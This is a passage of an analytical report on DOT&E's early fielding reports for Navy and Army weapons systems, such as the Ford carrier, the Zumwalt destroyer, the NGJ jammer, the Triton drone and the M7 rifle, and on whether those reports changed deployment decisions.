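The early fielding reports on the Navy's newest jammer, the carrier Gerald R. Ford and the destroyer Zumwalt are all classified, as are two of the three on the Triton drone. Outsiders have to rely on the testing office's annual reports, which give a few pages to each major system. These entries usually describe the tests and refer readers with a security clearance to the early fielding report for the results.

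An entry in DOT&E's annual report may differ from the early report on the same system. DOT&E often writes the entry later, sometimes with newer data, so a failure rate in it may never have been in the early report. The entry also leaves out classified information. The findings below are DOT&E's public ones and may not match those in the early reports, except in the few places where DOT&E has disclosed what an early report contained.

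Five Navy systems have left enough of a public record to follow from early use to later testing.

| System | When the Navy put it into use | Early fielding report | Initial operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zumwalt destroyer | August 2022 | October or November 2022 | Began in October 2021, likely to continue into fiscal 2027 |
| Ford aircraft carrier | May 2023, after a shorter cruise in 2022 | April 2023 | Began in September 2022, likely to end in fiscal 2027 |
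| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | November 2023 | April 2023 | Began in July 2024, report due in fiscal 2026 |
| Triton drone | Declared operational in mid-2023 | August 2023, January 2024 and May 2025 | Not begun by the end of fiscal 2025 |
| Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band | July 2024 | November 2024 | July to December 2024, report in July 2025 |

DOT&E reported on the carrier and the missile before their main deployment or fielding, although the law does not require reports that early. Only the jammer has finished its initial operational test, so it is the best case for comparing an early assessment with a full one.

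### The jammer before and after its full test

The jammer's two pods hang under the wings of the EA-18G Growler, the Navy's electronic attack jet. The Navy wants the jammer to jam with more power and from farther away than the ALQ-99 pods it is replacing, which entered service in 1971.

The program was behind in its testing from the start of production. According to DOT&E's *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (NGJ-MB)*, the Navy approved the move into production without completing a planned period of tests. In April 2023 Navy officials certified the jammer as ready for its initial operational test, but DOT&E refused to let the test begin because it had no approved plan and engineers were still changing the design to correct faults. Testers might therefore have evaluated a version that would never be fielded. That July the program missed a trial on the Nevada ranges because the jammer was too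 immature.

DOT&E approved a test plan in July 2024, and the test began. That month the Navy deployed the jammer with an electronic attack squadron. The deployed pods ran software version 5.2, while the testers used the newer 5.3 series.

The Navy fielded the pods at the beginning of July, and the early fielding report followed four months later, in November. DOT&E has disclosed that the report's data ended when the pods were fielded, so the report must have included little or nothing from the initial operational test. That test was nearly over by the time Congress could read the report.

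The older evidence came from integrated tests, which serve both the engineers and the operational testers. They included Red Flag, a large air combat exercise, in March 2024. DOT&E observed that exercise but had not approved a test plan for it. The table compares DOT&E's public assessment for fiscal 2024 with its assessment after the full test.

| Question | Fiscal 2024, before the full results | Fiscal 2025, after the full test |
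|---|---|---|
| Is it effective? | Too little data | At least as effective as the old pods against the threats on the test ranges, and sometimes better |
| Is it suitable? | Too little data, but reliability was a serious problem | Not suitable, mainly because of poor reliability |
| Can crews maintain it? | No verdict | Yes, and they found the training adequate |
| Can it withstand cyberattack? | Too little data | Verdict classified |

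The warning about reliability proved correct. Early failures had come mostly from hardware, and after engineers fixed many of those, the remaining ones seemed to come mostly from software. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E saw a marked improvement and thought a strong reversal was possible, but a year later the jammer was still too unreliable to support operational missions. A commander who had planned in 2024 for frequent pod failures would have been right.

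The early assessment was much less useful for judging effectiveness. It had too little data, so the jammer could still have been worse than the ALQ-99. The full test ruled that out, but only for the threats it included. DOT&E said the ranges could not reproduce a sufficiently complex electromagnetic environment or the most advanced enemy systems, so it used computer models to fill part of the gap. Matching pods from 1971 is also a modest achievement for a jammer meant to defeat modern radar, although the classified report may contain stronger findings.

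The Navy was more confident in public. It declared the jammer operational in December 2024, between the two reports. Its announcement, printed in Seapower's *US Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability for the Next-Generation Jammer Mid-Band System* (2025), described "a quantum leap in capability over legacy systems".

The comparison is less exact because the "not suitable" verdict applies to the 5.3 software series, whereas the first squadron deployed with 5.2. Its pods may have been less reliable than the ones DOT&E judged, since reliability was improving, but the public record does not show whether they were.

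### The Ford's catapults and arresting gear

The Gerald R. Ford is the first of a new class of aircraft carriers. Electromagnetic catapults launch its aircraft, and a new kind of arresting gear stops them when they land. If either breaks down, the ship can launch or recover fewer aircraft.

By the time of the early fielding report in April 2023, the carrier Gerald R. Ford had been through two long periods of testing at sea. According to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, the ship spent nearly eight weeks in the Atlantic in October and November 2022. Aircraft made 896 landings, excluding pilot qualification landings, but the ship never carried more than about three-quarters of its full air wing. In March 2023 it took a representative air wing to sea for a month-long combat exercise and recorded 1,600 landings. The Navy had also tested the ship's defenses against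 drones and small boats, and set off three underwater explosions near the hull to test how well it withstood the shock.

DOT&E has said that the early report covers these tests and gives details on the catapults, arresting gear, weapons elevators and radar. The report's conclusions are secret, but DOT&E has published failure rates for the catapults and arresting gear.

| Period | Catapult launches per failure | Arresting gear landings per failure |
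|---|---|---|
| Early trials on the ship | About 75 | About 76 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 460 | 115 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 614 | 460 |
| Fiscal 2023 | Little change | Little change |
| Requirement | 4,166 | 16,500 |

The early rates are based on 10 failures in 747 launches and 10 in 763 landings. Defense Daily reported these counts and the requirements. The later rates don't show some of the variation between rounds of testing. The Maritime Executive reported that the catapults ran for about 600 launches between failures in the spring of 2022 but did worse in another round.

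If failures occur at random at a constant average rate, the probability of at least one failure in n landings is 1 − e^(−n/m), where m is the average number of landings per failure. On a busy day with 150 landings, the probability is about 28 percent if m is 460, and it would be about 0.9 percent if the arresting gear met its requirement. For 150 catapult launches, the probability is 22 percent at the reported failure rate and would be 3.5 percent at the required rate.

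New hardware and software had improved the arresting gear, but the measured rate hardly changed in fiscal 2023. DOT&E explained that its figures for that year included many brief failures that earlier developmental tests had not reported. Any of them would have stopped an aircraft from landing. The stricter count therefore accounts for part of the apparent lack of progress.

The crew had become more skilled and some repairs were faster. The new flight deck also seemed to let crews prepare aircraft for their next flight more efficiently than on the older Nimitz class. But nobody had yet tested how many flights a day the ship could sustain in a war. The Navy had planned that test for the March exercise and then postponed it. The Navy also had not fired the ship's missiles at targets that imitate enemy anti-ship missiles. DOT&E could not judge whether the ship was effective or suitable.

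The Ford deployed in May 2023 and returned 262 days later. DOT&E reported that the ship's aircraft flew often enough to carry out the missions commanders assigned, and the Navy reported 8,725 landings. At one failure in every 460 landings, the arresting gear would have failed about 19 times. DOT&E could not check this estimate because it did not receive enough data from the deployment to update its figures. By the end of fiscal 2025, the Navy had not scored any arresting gear data for the operational test, which had begun three years earlier.

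The unreliable equipment also disrupted testing. The Navy scheduled a four-day demonstration of sustained flying for June 2025, then postponed it because the catapults and arresting gear needed unplanned maintenance and the ship's schedule had little room. Maintenance problems also prevented the missile firings that year.

Some later tests produced results. In January 2025 the crew practiced responding to simulated damage from four weapon hits. The trial showed that the ship's design supports strong damage control, but the trial and its preparations also revealed that some vital systems depended on one another in ways the Navy had not known about. The crew could not have learned of those connections from the early report. In March 2024 testers examined the ship's cyber defenses while it was in port. The Navy believes it now has enough data to judge those defenses, but DOT&E disagrees and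 wants a test at sea.

Repairs have been slow. DOT&E noted in three successive annual reports that fixes for faults in the combat system, which controls the ship's defenses, remained largely unfunded. In fiscal 2026, however, the Navy set aside money for a fourth arresting gear engine, which it had originally left out to cut costs. It hopes to install the engine in fiscal 2029, and DOT&E expects the addition to make landings more dependable.

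### A destroyer with an untested main mission

The three ships of the Zumwalt class are hard to detect on radar. The Navy designed them to attack targets on land, but in 2019 it changed their main mission to attacking ships in the open ocean. DOT&E advised the Navy to finish the initial operational test before the first deployment.

The Navy's Zumwalt had been at sea for weeks or months on its first operational voyage when the early fielding report appeared. The voyage lasted from August to November 2022, according to the Department of Defense's *DDG 1000 SAR DEC 2022* (2022), a status report on the program. DOT&E has publicly given two dates for the early fielding report. Its *DDG 1000* and the next two annual entries date the report to November 2022, but DOT&E later gave the date as October.

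| Mission or danger | Testing by the first voyage | Later testing |
|---|---|---|
| Surface combat | Complete | None needed for this part of the test |
| Attack by aircraft and missiles | Seven test events, with some performance limits found | Four live missile tests in December 2023, then computer simulations |
| Attacking ships in the open ocean | No approved test strategy | One Tomahawk missile launch in early 2025 |
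| Submarines and torpedoes | Torpedo defense test complete, submarine test postponed | The Navy dropped the undersea mission |
| Cyberattack | No tests of the ship | Tests from November 2022 to March 2023, results classified |
| Underwater explosions | No full-ship shock trial planned | Still no money or date for one |

The largest gap in testing at the time of the voyage was the destroyer's main job, which the Navy did not test until early 2025. In that test, a sister ship launched a Tomahawk successfully, but communication problems prevented the crew from completing the secondary objectives.

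The Navy decided that it no longer needed the class to fight submarines, so it planned to remove the requirement for undersea testing rather than do the missing tests. This was reasonable if commanders never use the ships that way, but an enemy submarine can still attack them. DOT&E noted that nobody had fully evaluated how the ships would cope with undersea threats.

DOT&E's conclusions in the early report are harder to determine. In its public entry for fiscal 2022, the office said it had too little data for even a preliminary assessment of effectiveness or suitability. A year later, DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* referred to a preliminary assessment of air defense in the classified early report. The office may have been willing to give Congress tentative judgments it would not publish, or it may have used the term "preliminary assessment" loosely. Three years after the voyage,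 it still had too little data to reach a verdict or change its preliminary assessment.

The Navy's computer models of battle damage do not match the ships as built, and the Navy says it lacks the money and time to update the models. Without accurate models and a shock trial, DOT&E cannot determine how well the ships would survive a hit. The office has asked the Navy each year to document the resulting risk to the crews.

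Early deployments also delayed testing. In March 2025 the Navy sent the sister ship, the Michael Monsoor, to sea with some test events unfinished, which pushed the expected end of the initial test into fiscal 2027. The Ford's deployment had postponed its damage trial by about a year. A deployed ship has less time for tests, so early fielding can prolong the uncertainty that the early report describes. DOT&E plans to cover the Monsoor's deployment in a classified "interim operational testing assessment", so a count of early fielding reports may omit it.

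### Three early reports on a drone without a full test

The Triton is a large unmanned aircraft that monitors the sea from high altitude. It takes images, tracks ships, and collects signals intelligence, meaning radio and radar emissions. The Navy needs it to take over part of the work of the EP-3E, an aging spy plane. Congress has barred the Navy from retiring the EP-3E until the Navy has an equal or better replacement.

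The Navy planned to start the initial operational test in January 2023. DOT&E refused to approve the plan because the signals equipment had too many faults for a realistic test. The Navy declared the drone operational that summer anyway.

The office has since written three early fielding reports. The first, in August 2023, covered software version 4.1.2.3. The second, in January 2024, is unclassified but covers only the adequacy of the testing. The third, in May 2025, covers several later versions. DOT&E had planned to issue it in December 2024 but waited to include results from additional tests, including three flights devoted to signals intelligence, so Congress received more evidence.

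DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, the public entry for fiscal 2025, reported that the drone's imaging and tracking worked about as well in version 4.1.2.3 as in the version before it, but that the newer version was unlikely to be reliable enough for the number of flights the Navy planned. The office did not know how well the drone performed its main mission, signals intelligence. More flights alone might not have answered that question, because the Navy had not demonstrated a dependable way to collect the signals data for analysis.

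By then the Navy had fielded five more versions without any operational test of whether they were effective or suitable. A report's date doesn't reliably show which version it covers. The fiscal 2025 entry links the January 2024 report to version 4.1.2.6, but DOT&E's list of reports for fiscal 2024 links it to version 4.1.2.4.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025) found that the Navy had declared the drone ready despite faults that could keep it from accomplishing missions. It also found that the program office had left faults from developmental testing uncorrected, and that some of these prevented the initial operational test. The Navy's reason, according to the passage of the audit quoted by Breaking Defense, was that the drone was useful to the fleet even with its faults. That may well be true of its cameras and radar. A Navy official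 expected to complete the initial test by November 2025, but it had not begun by the end of the fiscal year that September.

### A missile, a radar plane and a software update

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile closely resembles the hypothetical missile described earlier. The Navy began the program in response to an urgent request from the Pacific Fleet in 2008. In early 2023 it announced that it would field the missile before the initial operational test. DOT&E issued its classified early fielding report that April, seven months before the Navy fielded the missile.

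The public record does not include a hit rate. DOT&E has disclosed that the live shots took place in benign conditions and that testers used computer simulations for more realistic ones. In July 2024, after the missile was in service, the Navy tried to test a live warhead against a target at sea but failed to collect the data it needed. In March 2025, more than a year after aircrews got the missile, the Navy fired seven at a moving target in its first test under more demanding and realistic conditions. DOT&E will give the results in another classified report.

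The E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar plane that finds targets and directs other aircraft, is a rare case in which a conclusion from a classified early report is public. DOT&E issued an early fielding report on the plane's fourth major software package in June 2024. While testing the next package in 2025, the office saw that the aircraft were often unavailable, broke down and lacked adequate support. It disclosed that its early report had reached a similar assessment of suitability, as had its report on the third package, so the problems had persisted across three packages.

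The Navy released new software for its F/A-18 and EA-18G jets faster than it could finish testing it. DOT&E's early fielding report of March 2025 covered versions 23.2.1 to 23.2.3. Testers had found several problems, so the Navy released three more versions to correct them. It tested the last of these on the F/A-18 but lacked the funds for the final planned tests on the EA-18G. DOT&E was still waiting for the data when it wrote its annual report, and by then the Navy was testing the next year's software. DOT&E recommended that the Navy finish those tests before fielding later versions.

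### Recurring kinds of finding

The findings on the five main systems fall into four groups. If a group has no public findings for a system, the system may have no problem of that kind, or DOT&E may have kept the finding secret.

| System | Unreliable parts | Immature software or electronics | Missing realistic tests | Cyber defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Yes, even after the full test | Yes, software caused most later faults | Newest threats not available on ranges | Verdict classified |
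| Ford | Yes, in catapults and arresting gear | Some elevator faults require outside help | No wartime flying test or missile defense firings aboard | Port test complete, sea test disputed |
| Zumwalt | No public finding | Communication problems in one missile test | Main mission untested at first use | Tested after first voyage, results classified |
| Triton | Yes, for the version fielded in 2023 | Yes, in the signals equipment | No realistic test of signals intelligence | First assessment in 2025, classified |
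| Anti-ship missile | No public finding | No public finding | Live shots in benign conditions | First major test in 2025 |

Early findings about reliability seem to be the most dependable, since testers can count how often an arresting gear fails without having an enemy missile to test against. Early warnings about reliability proved right in all three cases here, though that is a small sample. The jammer's problem persisted after its full test, the E-2D's persisted into the next software package, and the Ford's catapults were about as reliable in fiscal 2025 as two years before.

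Software faults are harder to track because the Navy can replace the software before DOT&E finishes evaluating it. An update may make an old report obsolete, so a useful report has to identify the version troops are using.

Every system in the table lacked realistic tests when the Navy put it into use. The programs were not always at fault. The jammer's testers, for example, had no range that could reproduce the newest enemy radar. The Navy tests ship defenses using a retired warship, the Paul F. Foster, which it plans to take out of service in fiscal 2029. It has not yet chosen a replacement, so later carriers could also enter use without realistic tests.

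Cyber weaknesses are the least visible in these cases because DOT&E usually states in its public entries only whether testers had carried out the cyber tests. Publishing the exact weaknesses could help an attacker, but without those details outsiders cannot tell whether the Navy fielded a system with poor cyber defenses or one whose defenses nobody had tested.

A fifth problem, in several of the cases, is that the Navy used or tested a system without collecting the necessary data. The Ford's long deployment could have shown how its arresting gear performs over thousands of landings. The missile's live warhead test could have helped validate models of the damage the missile does. An early fielding report can draw attention to such gaps, but the office depends on the services to collect the data.

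### How far the public cases can be generalized

A single case can show that one version of a system had a fault, or that the Navy put it into use before a certain test, but not how often such faults occur across the Pentagon's weapons. It also can't show that an early fielding report led to a repair if DOT&E made the same recommendation elsewhere, as it did in several annual reports on the Ford.

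The Navy is overrepresented in early fielding reports from fiscal 2023 to 2025, owning 16 of the 20 systems and software releases they covered, including all six in fiscal 2024. The Army's new rifle reached soldiers by a different route and may have different problems. Urgent equipment for the Iraq and Afghanistan wars may also have different problems, including the Stryker Mobile Gun System, for which there is no public summary.

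Troubled programs also leave longer public records. The Triton and the Zumwalt appear in the annual report every year, partly because their initial tests remain unfinished, while a system that passes quickly may need only one or two entries. But a short record does not prove that a system passed, because DOT&E can stop overseeing tests before they are finished. It did so in July 2025 with another anti-ship missile system, which the Navy already uses on Littoral Combat Ships. The Navy intends to finish those tests in fiscal 2027, but DOT&E will not assess whether the system is effective or suitable.

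## Whether the reports changed fielding decisions

The services have changed fielding decisions after bad test results, but public records rarely connect the change to an early fielding report. In 2016 Special Operations Command dropped a plan to field a gunship early after crews found it barely usable, but there was no early fielding report on it. In 2018 the Navy decided to remove a torpedo defense system from its aircraft carriers. DOT&E had written several early fielding reports on that system, and the Navy had kept deploying it.

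### What would count as a change

In the earlier invented missile example, a carrier sails with 12 missiles in July, and the director reports in August that nobody has tested them against decoys. The Navy could recall the missiles, hold back the next carrier's missiles until it had run a test with decoys, or forbid crews to rely on the missile against the best-defended ships. Engineers could improve the missile's seeker, and commanders could tell crews to fire four missiles at each ship instead of one. Congress could withhold the money for the next batch.

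A recall is the least likely effect of a report, because Congress allowed the report to come after the decision to deploy. The officials who approved the deployment would have to reverse themselves while the carrier was at sea, whereas new firing instructions require little more than a message to the ship. The most likely effects are also the hardest for outsiders to see, because firing instructions are usually secret but a recall would probably become public.

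### The gunship that stayed out of service

The AC-130J Ghostrider is a gunship that Special Operations Command builds by adding guns, missiles and sensors to an existing MC-130J. From December 2015 to March 2016, an Air Force squadron tested the first version, Block 10, on 18 flights totaling 74 hours. The testing was meant partly to help the command decide whether to field Block 10 early.

DOT&E reported that the aircraft entered the test with 79 unresolved urgent faults, 19 of them in the most serious category, and that the test revealed ten more. The mission computers overloaded, the laser that marks targets often failed to fire, and the 30 mm gun was inaccurate. Crew members carried explosive shells through a cabin full of trip hazards. Almost none of those surveyed rated the system usable. However, the missiles and guided bombs hit eight targets with one shot each, and mission reliability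 exceeded the required 82 percent.

The command then decided not to field Block 10 early. DOT&E does not give the command's reasons. The bad test is an obvious explanation, but the command also had good reason to wait for the improved Block 20. By the end of September 2016 the program had produced only four gunships. An accident had left the first unable to fly, and the fourth, delivered in July, was already a Block 20, so early fielding would have given the command two aircraft at most. Engineers had also designed Block 20 to fix eight of the nine most serious faults still open.

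The command never made the decision that would have required an early fielding report. If the test results changed the command's mind, they could do so because they arrived before it had committed itself. The Army once had a similar experience with battlefield sensors for infantry brigades. Some met their formal requirements, which were only to produce recognizable pictures of faces at set distances. But in realistic tests, enemy soldiers easily spotted the large antennas that sent the pictures back. According to DOT&E, the Army then canceled the parts of the program it did not need.

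### Torpedo defenses on aircraft carriers

By 2014 the Navy had been working for more than ten years on a way to destroy torpedoes aimed at its surface ships. It had sped up the work because of the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in March 2010 and an urgent request from the Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East. It had also decided to protect carriers and supply ships instead of destroyers. In the system, a string of underwater microphones towed behind the ship detected an incoming torpedo, and the crew then launched a small torpedo to intercept it.

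| Date | What the Navy did | What DOT&E reported |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Deployed the carrier George H. W. Bush with the first set | No early fielding report yet |
| April 2014 | Kept the Bush at sea until November | Some ability to detect certain torpedoes, mostly in easy conditions |
| March 2015 | Deployed the Theodore Roosevelt with a second set | No effective capability shown against realistic attacks |
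| Late 2015 to 2017 | Deployed four more carriers with the system, including the Bush again | Recommendations from the 2015 report still open |
| July to September 2016 | Cut the program's funding from fiscal 2018 onward | Later asked the Navy to restore the money |
| April 2018 | Had already stopped funding development | Still too little data to judge effectiveness or suitability |
| September 2018 | Suspended the program and planned to remove the equipment | Ended its oversight |

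DOT&E had planned its first report for early 2014, according to its *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*, but issued it two months after the Bush sailed. In March, while the ship was deployed, the Navy discovered a fault in the interceptor's arming device that would have made the weapon much less effective. DOT&E's *SSTD TWS & CAT* reports that engineers developed a correction but could not install it on the deployed weapons because of safety concerns and the ship's schedule. The Navy later fielded the correction, and explosive tests in 2015 suggested that it worked. The Navy clearly repaired the weapon after early fielding, but it found the fault itself, and DOT&E updated its report only after the Navy briefed the office.

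It is also doubtful that DOT&E's advice kept the system's active sonar, which sends out sound pulses to find torpedoes, off the Roosevelt. DOT&E recommended that the Navy fix and retest the sonar before deploying it on the ship. The Navy had wanted to send it, however, and left it behind only because the contractor could not produce a working one in time. The contractor had already been redesigning the sonar since an earlier model failed in 2011. The sonar became much more reliable by 2017, but none of the carriers deployed with a working one.

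The most critical findings had little visible effect for more than a year. *SSTD TWS and CAT*, DOT&E's entry for fiscal 2015, listed 14 unresolved recommendations from the March 2015 early fielding report. Meanwhile, the Navy was installing the system on more carriers. DOT&E thought that most of the detection ability came from contractors who sailed with the ships and listened for torpedoes. The Navy had added these contractors before the first early fielding report, so it could not have been responding to that report.

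Early deployment also slowed the program, because the same small group had to build sets, keep them working at sea and develop the full system. In its next entry, also titled *SSTD TWS and CAT*, DOT&E blamed early fielding for a three-to-four-year delay in delivering the defense the Navy had originally specified. The deployments provided little data because crews rarely put the microphones in the water.

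The Navy decided to remove the equipment five months after the last update to the early fielding report. In that update, DOT&E described the interceptor's reliability as uncertain and its ability to destroy a torpedo as untested, according to its *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*. James Geurts, the Navy's acquisition chief, gave a reason consistent with that assessment. He told reporters that the Navy had compared the system's effectiveness with its cost and decided to "pull that off the ships", according to Defense Daily. The wider torpedo defense program had by then received more than $760 million, according to The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers* (2019).

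Geurts did not mention an early fielding report in those remarks. The Navy had made the decisive funding cut two years earlier, so the 2018 update could not have caused it, though the critical 2015 report might have contributed. The cut also went against the advice of DOT&E, which asked in its fiscal 2017 entry, *SSTD TWS CAT*, for money to finish developing and testing the defense. The reports may have helped persuade officials that the system was not worth its cost, but the Navy ran the tests and could have reached the same conclusion from its own results.

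### A torpedo upgrade with an untested change

US submarines fire the Mk 48 heavy torpedo at ships and other submarines. The Navy began operational tests of new software for the torpedo, called Advanced Processor Build 5, in fiscal 2018. It postponed the tests against surface ships because more development work remained, and DOT&E reported that the Navy expected to finish testing in early 2020.

The Navy fielded the upgrade in May 2019, four months before DOT&E issued its classified early fielding report on September 23. Crews were still testing the upgrade in August, and by then they had fired 38 torpedoes with the new software at US submarines, DOT&E reported. In its public assessment, quoted by Inside Defense (2020), the office found no apparent loss in the torpedo's ability to find and approach targets compared with the previous version, and some improvement in certain scenarios, but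 one "primary modification" remained untested.

These findings gave the Navy little reason to recall the torpedo. It seemed at least as good as what it replaced, and the untested change was a reason for more testing. The tests took longer than planned, and DOT&E later expected them to end in early 2021. The office eventually judged the upgrade suitable but vulnerable to cyberattack. About two years after the early fielding report, DOT&E was still telling the Navy to address its recommendations. It did not specify which were outstanding, so the Navy may already have acted on some of them.

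### The Army's new rifle

The Army began issuing the Next Generation Squad Weapons in March 2024 under an urgent materiel release, an approval for equipment that troops need quickly. They include the M7 rifle (formerly the XM7), the M250 automatic rifle, a computerized sight and new 6.8 mm ammunition. Soldiers took part in an operational assessment at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, that October. DOT&E issued its early fielding report in June 2025, fifteen months after fielding began.

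DOT&E has published more of this report's findings than it usually does for Navy systems. Soldiers consistently passed their shooting tests and could engage distant targets. The special-purpose ammunition was generally more lethal than the equivalent round for the old M4 carbine. The weapons also worked safely in parachute jumps. But they needed to be more reliable, safer and better suited to the cold. Soldiers reported ill effects from gases escaping their weapons and worried about the extreme heat of the suppressors, which muffle the shot. Most of the automatic rifles with the new sight did not hold their zero, so bullets no longer landed where soldiers aimed.

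In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing the operational tests of these weapons, though it kept overseeing their live-fire tests. It said it had completed the testing and reporting needed for the fielding and full-rate production decisions. Its public entry lists only one report on the operational tests, the early fielding report. The early report therefore seems to have replaced a later one, which the wording of section 4171 does not rule out.

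POGO objected that such a novel rifle needed more operational testing. DOT&E had written in its previous annual report that the rifle and sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The new ammunition also reduces the number of rounds a soldier carries, from 210 with the M4 to 140 with the M7. POGO wanted a test of whether a squad with fewer but more powerful rounds would fight better.

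The Army kept issuing the weapons while it worked on changes. South (2025) reported in *Next Generation Squad Weapon continues fielding, seeing upgrades* that developers were working on a carbine version of the M7 in October 2025. A year later the Army announced that it would begin fielding the M8, a lighter and shorter carbine, in December 2026 in place of the M7. In *It’s official*, Seck (2026) attributed the change to soldier feedback, some of which was blistering, according to Seck (2026) in *Sig Sauer develops 25-round mag for Army’s next-gen rifle*. Seven of the manufacturer's new 25-round magazines would hold 175 rounds, making up half the difference between the M7 and M4 ammunition loads.

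The early fielding report may have contributed to the new design, because some of its findings came from soldiers' complaints during the test. But soldiers could also complain directly to the Army and the manufacturer. The public findings do not cover the rifle's weight or length, which are the two things the Army has emphasized changing, although those changes may fall under the report's broader call for weapons that are easier to use. The carbine was under development within four months of the report, so engineers may have started on it before the report came out. DOT&E asked the Army to address all the report's recommendations, but it will not judge whether the M8 solves the problems with gas and heat unless it resumes oversight of operational testing.

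### When a report arrives before the equipment

A report is more likely to stop a deployment if officials receive it before the equipment goes out, as they did with the Ford carrier and the Mk 48 torpedo. DOT&E reported that the Navy asked for an urgent software change in late 2022 to help the torpedo in shallow water, and ran a limited test in July and August 2023. DOT&E issued a classified early fielding report in February 2024, and the Navy fielded the software the next month.

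The Navy therefore had the report in time and went ahead with fielding. The need was urgent and the report's verdict is secret, so the decision could have been sensible. But the test had not been realistic enough for DOT&E to judge the torpedo's performance from launch to target. In May 2025 the Navy fired 30 torpedoes in two fleet exercises, partly to learn more about the shallow-water software. DOT&E, which had asked for realistic testing, did not evaluate the results because it took the Mk 48 off its list for operational testing that July.

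The Navy also fielded two helicopter mine-hunting systems for the Littoral Combat Ship in fiscal 2016, one that finds mines with a laser and one that destroys them, without completing an initial operational test. DOT&E described their low reliability in a classified early fielding report in June 2016. Nine years later DOT&E still did not have enough data to judge them, and the program office did not plan to do the missing evaluation. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that ships with this equipment, together with other mine-clearing forces, could replace older minesweepers and helicopters in the Middle East.

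The Army planned to send two prototypes of its new air defense radar to Guam in late 2026, and DOT&E planned an early fielding report to inform that deployment. In an earlier trial, the radar had been unreliable and had taken too long to set up and move. If the report led the Army to hold back the prototypes or limit what commanders could use them for, that would be stronger evidence of influence than any of the older cases.

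### What the office says about its influence

Michael Gilmore, DOT&E's director from 2009 to early 2017, made the broadest claim for early fielding reports. He wrote in the office's annual report for fiscal 2016 that the problems they identified were "either fixed before deployment or made known to the combatant commanders". DOT&E did not say how many problems were in each group. The claim could be true even if the services had fixed nothing, as long as commanders received the reports. One of Gilmore's examples was the torpedo warning system, which the Navy deployed repeatedly while recommendations remained open.

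The claim that commanders receive the information is easier to accept. DOT&E says that by 2010 it had contacts in each combatant command, had a classified website for its reports, and had placed them in the Pentagon's technical library. Commanders could therefore learn about a weapon's limits, but this doesn't show whether they changed a plan as a result.

Gilmore's most detailed example of influence concerns the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles. The program had planned to test them only against the explosives named in its requirements, which were smaller than the bombs troops were facing in Iraq and Afghanistan. DOT&E insisted on larger charges. The tests revealed serious weaknesses and showed that some versions protected their crews much better than others. DOT&E reported this to commanders and Pentagon leaders despite the Army's resistance. Engineers then designed changes for both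 new vehicles and those already in the war zones. Gilmore believed these changes, and new tactics, had probably saved lives.

This example is more convincing than the general claim because it shows what the office did beyond the program's plans. Without the larger charges, the program might have learned of the weaknesses only from casualties. But the account comes from a director describing the office's achievements in a final annual report, and it does not specify which tactics changed. The example is good evidence that independent testing can change equipment already in use, but only indirect evidence about early fielding reports, because DOT&E filed its 2010 report on the vehicles as a special report.

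The office has not always won disputes over testing. In 2014 Gilmore recommended canceling a test of an interim version of the F-35 fighter because the test would delay development and confirm known weaknesses. The Pentagon's acquisition chief agreed. But the Army went ahead with a test of its air and missile defense network against Gilmore's advice, and the system was so immature that testers could evaluate less than a third of the measures of effectiveness. Both disputes were about whether to hold a test, so they are weak evidence of how a service responds when the office criticizes a deployment.

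The services can comment on the office's annual report, and the office prints their comments with it. If a service said there that an early fielding report had changed a deployment, that would be useful evidence, because a service has little reason to exaggerate the office's influence. A denial would be less informative, since the service might be defending its own decision. Because the comments respond to the annual report, they may not address the classified findings in an early fielding report.

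### What would have happened without the report

To show that a report changed a decision, one has to estimate what the service would have done without it. This is difficult because the service usually runs the test and sees the failures before the director writes about them. By then, its engineers may already be working on a repair, and its troops may be complaining.

An outsider cannot tell from the date of a withdrawal alone whether an early fielding report caused it. Suppose the services would withdraw 30 percent of troubled systems without a report and 40 percent with one. The reports would then be responsible for a quarter of the withdrawals that followed them, since (40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 0.25. The Navy's removal of its torpedo defenses, for example, could be in that quarter or among the withdrawals that would have happened anyway.

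A statistical comparison would do little to show whether the reports changed fielding decisions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study would need about 350 systems with reports and 350 without. Only 42 reports were issued in the 11 years for which counts are known. Comparable systems without reports would also be hard to find, because the law requires a report for every major system fielded early.

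The opposite mistake is possible too. An official who expects a critical report may drop a plan for early fielding before making a formal decision, so the reporting duty would prevent a deployment without producing a report. The gunship could be an example, although there is no direct evidence that the prospect of a report influenced Special Operations Command.

Internal Pentagon documents could settle some of these questions. The best evidence would be a decision memo that cites the early fielding report, or an order to change tactics that repeats one of the report's recommendations. Evidence that a service refused to make a repair and then agreed soon after the report would also help. Without such records, the evidence for each kind of change is uneven.

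| Kind of change | Best public example | Evidence that an early fielding report caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment stopped | Block 10 gunship | None, because there was no early fielding report |
| Deployment delayed or limited | No clear example in these cases | None |
| Equipment later withdrawn | Carrier torpedo defenses | Weak: the findings fit the Navy's reasons, but so did its own test results |
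| Fault fixed | Changes to the Army's rifle | Weak: soldiers also complained directly |
| Tactics changed | Mine-resistant vehicles | Indirect: the office's own account, based on other reports |
| Money withheld by Congress | No clear example in these cases | None |

Congress can use the budget to influence how a service fields a weapon. In 2023, the Navy moved an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile out of a rapid fielding program. DOT&E listed congressional funding changes in two earlier years among the causes, along with delays in development and production, but it did not connect those changes to an early fielding report. The Navy itself cut the funding for the carrier torpedo defenses.

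## What audits show about the office that writes the reports

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to stop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. Its authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and its oversight list lost about a third of its programs that year. The office must still write early fielding reports, but it now has fewer people to notice early deployments, follow the tests and write the reports.

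### How the auditors worked

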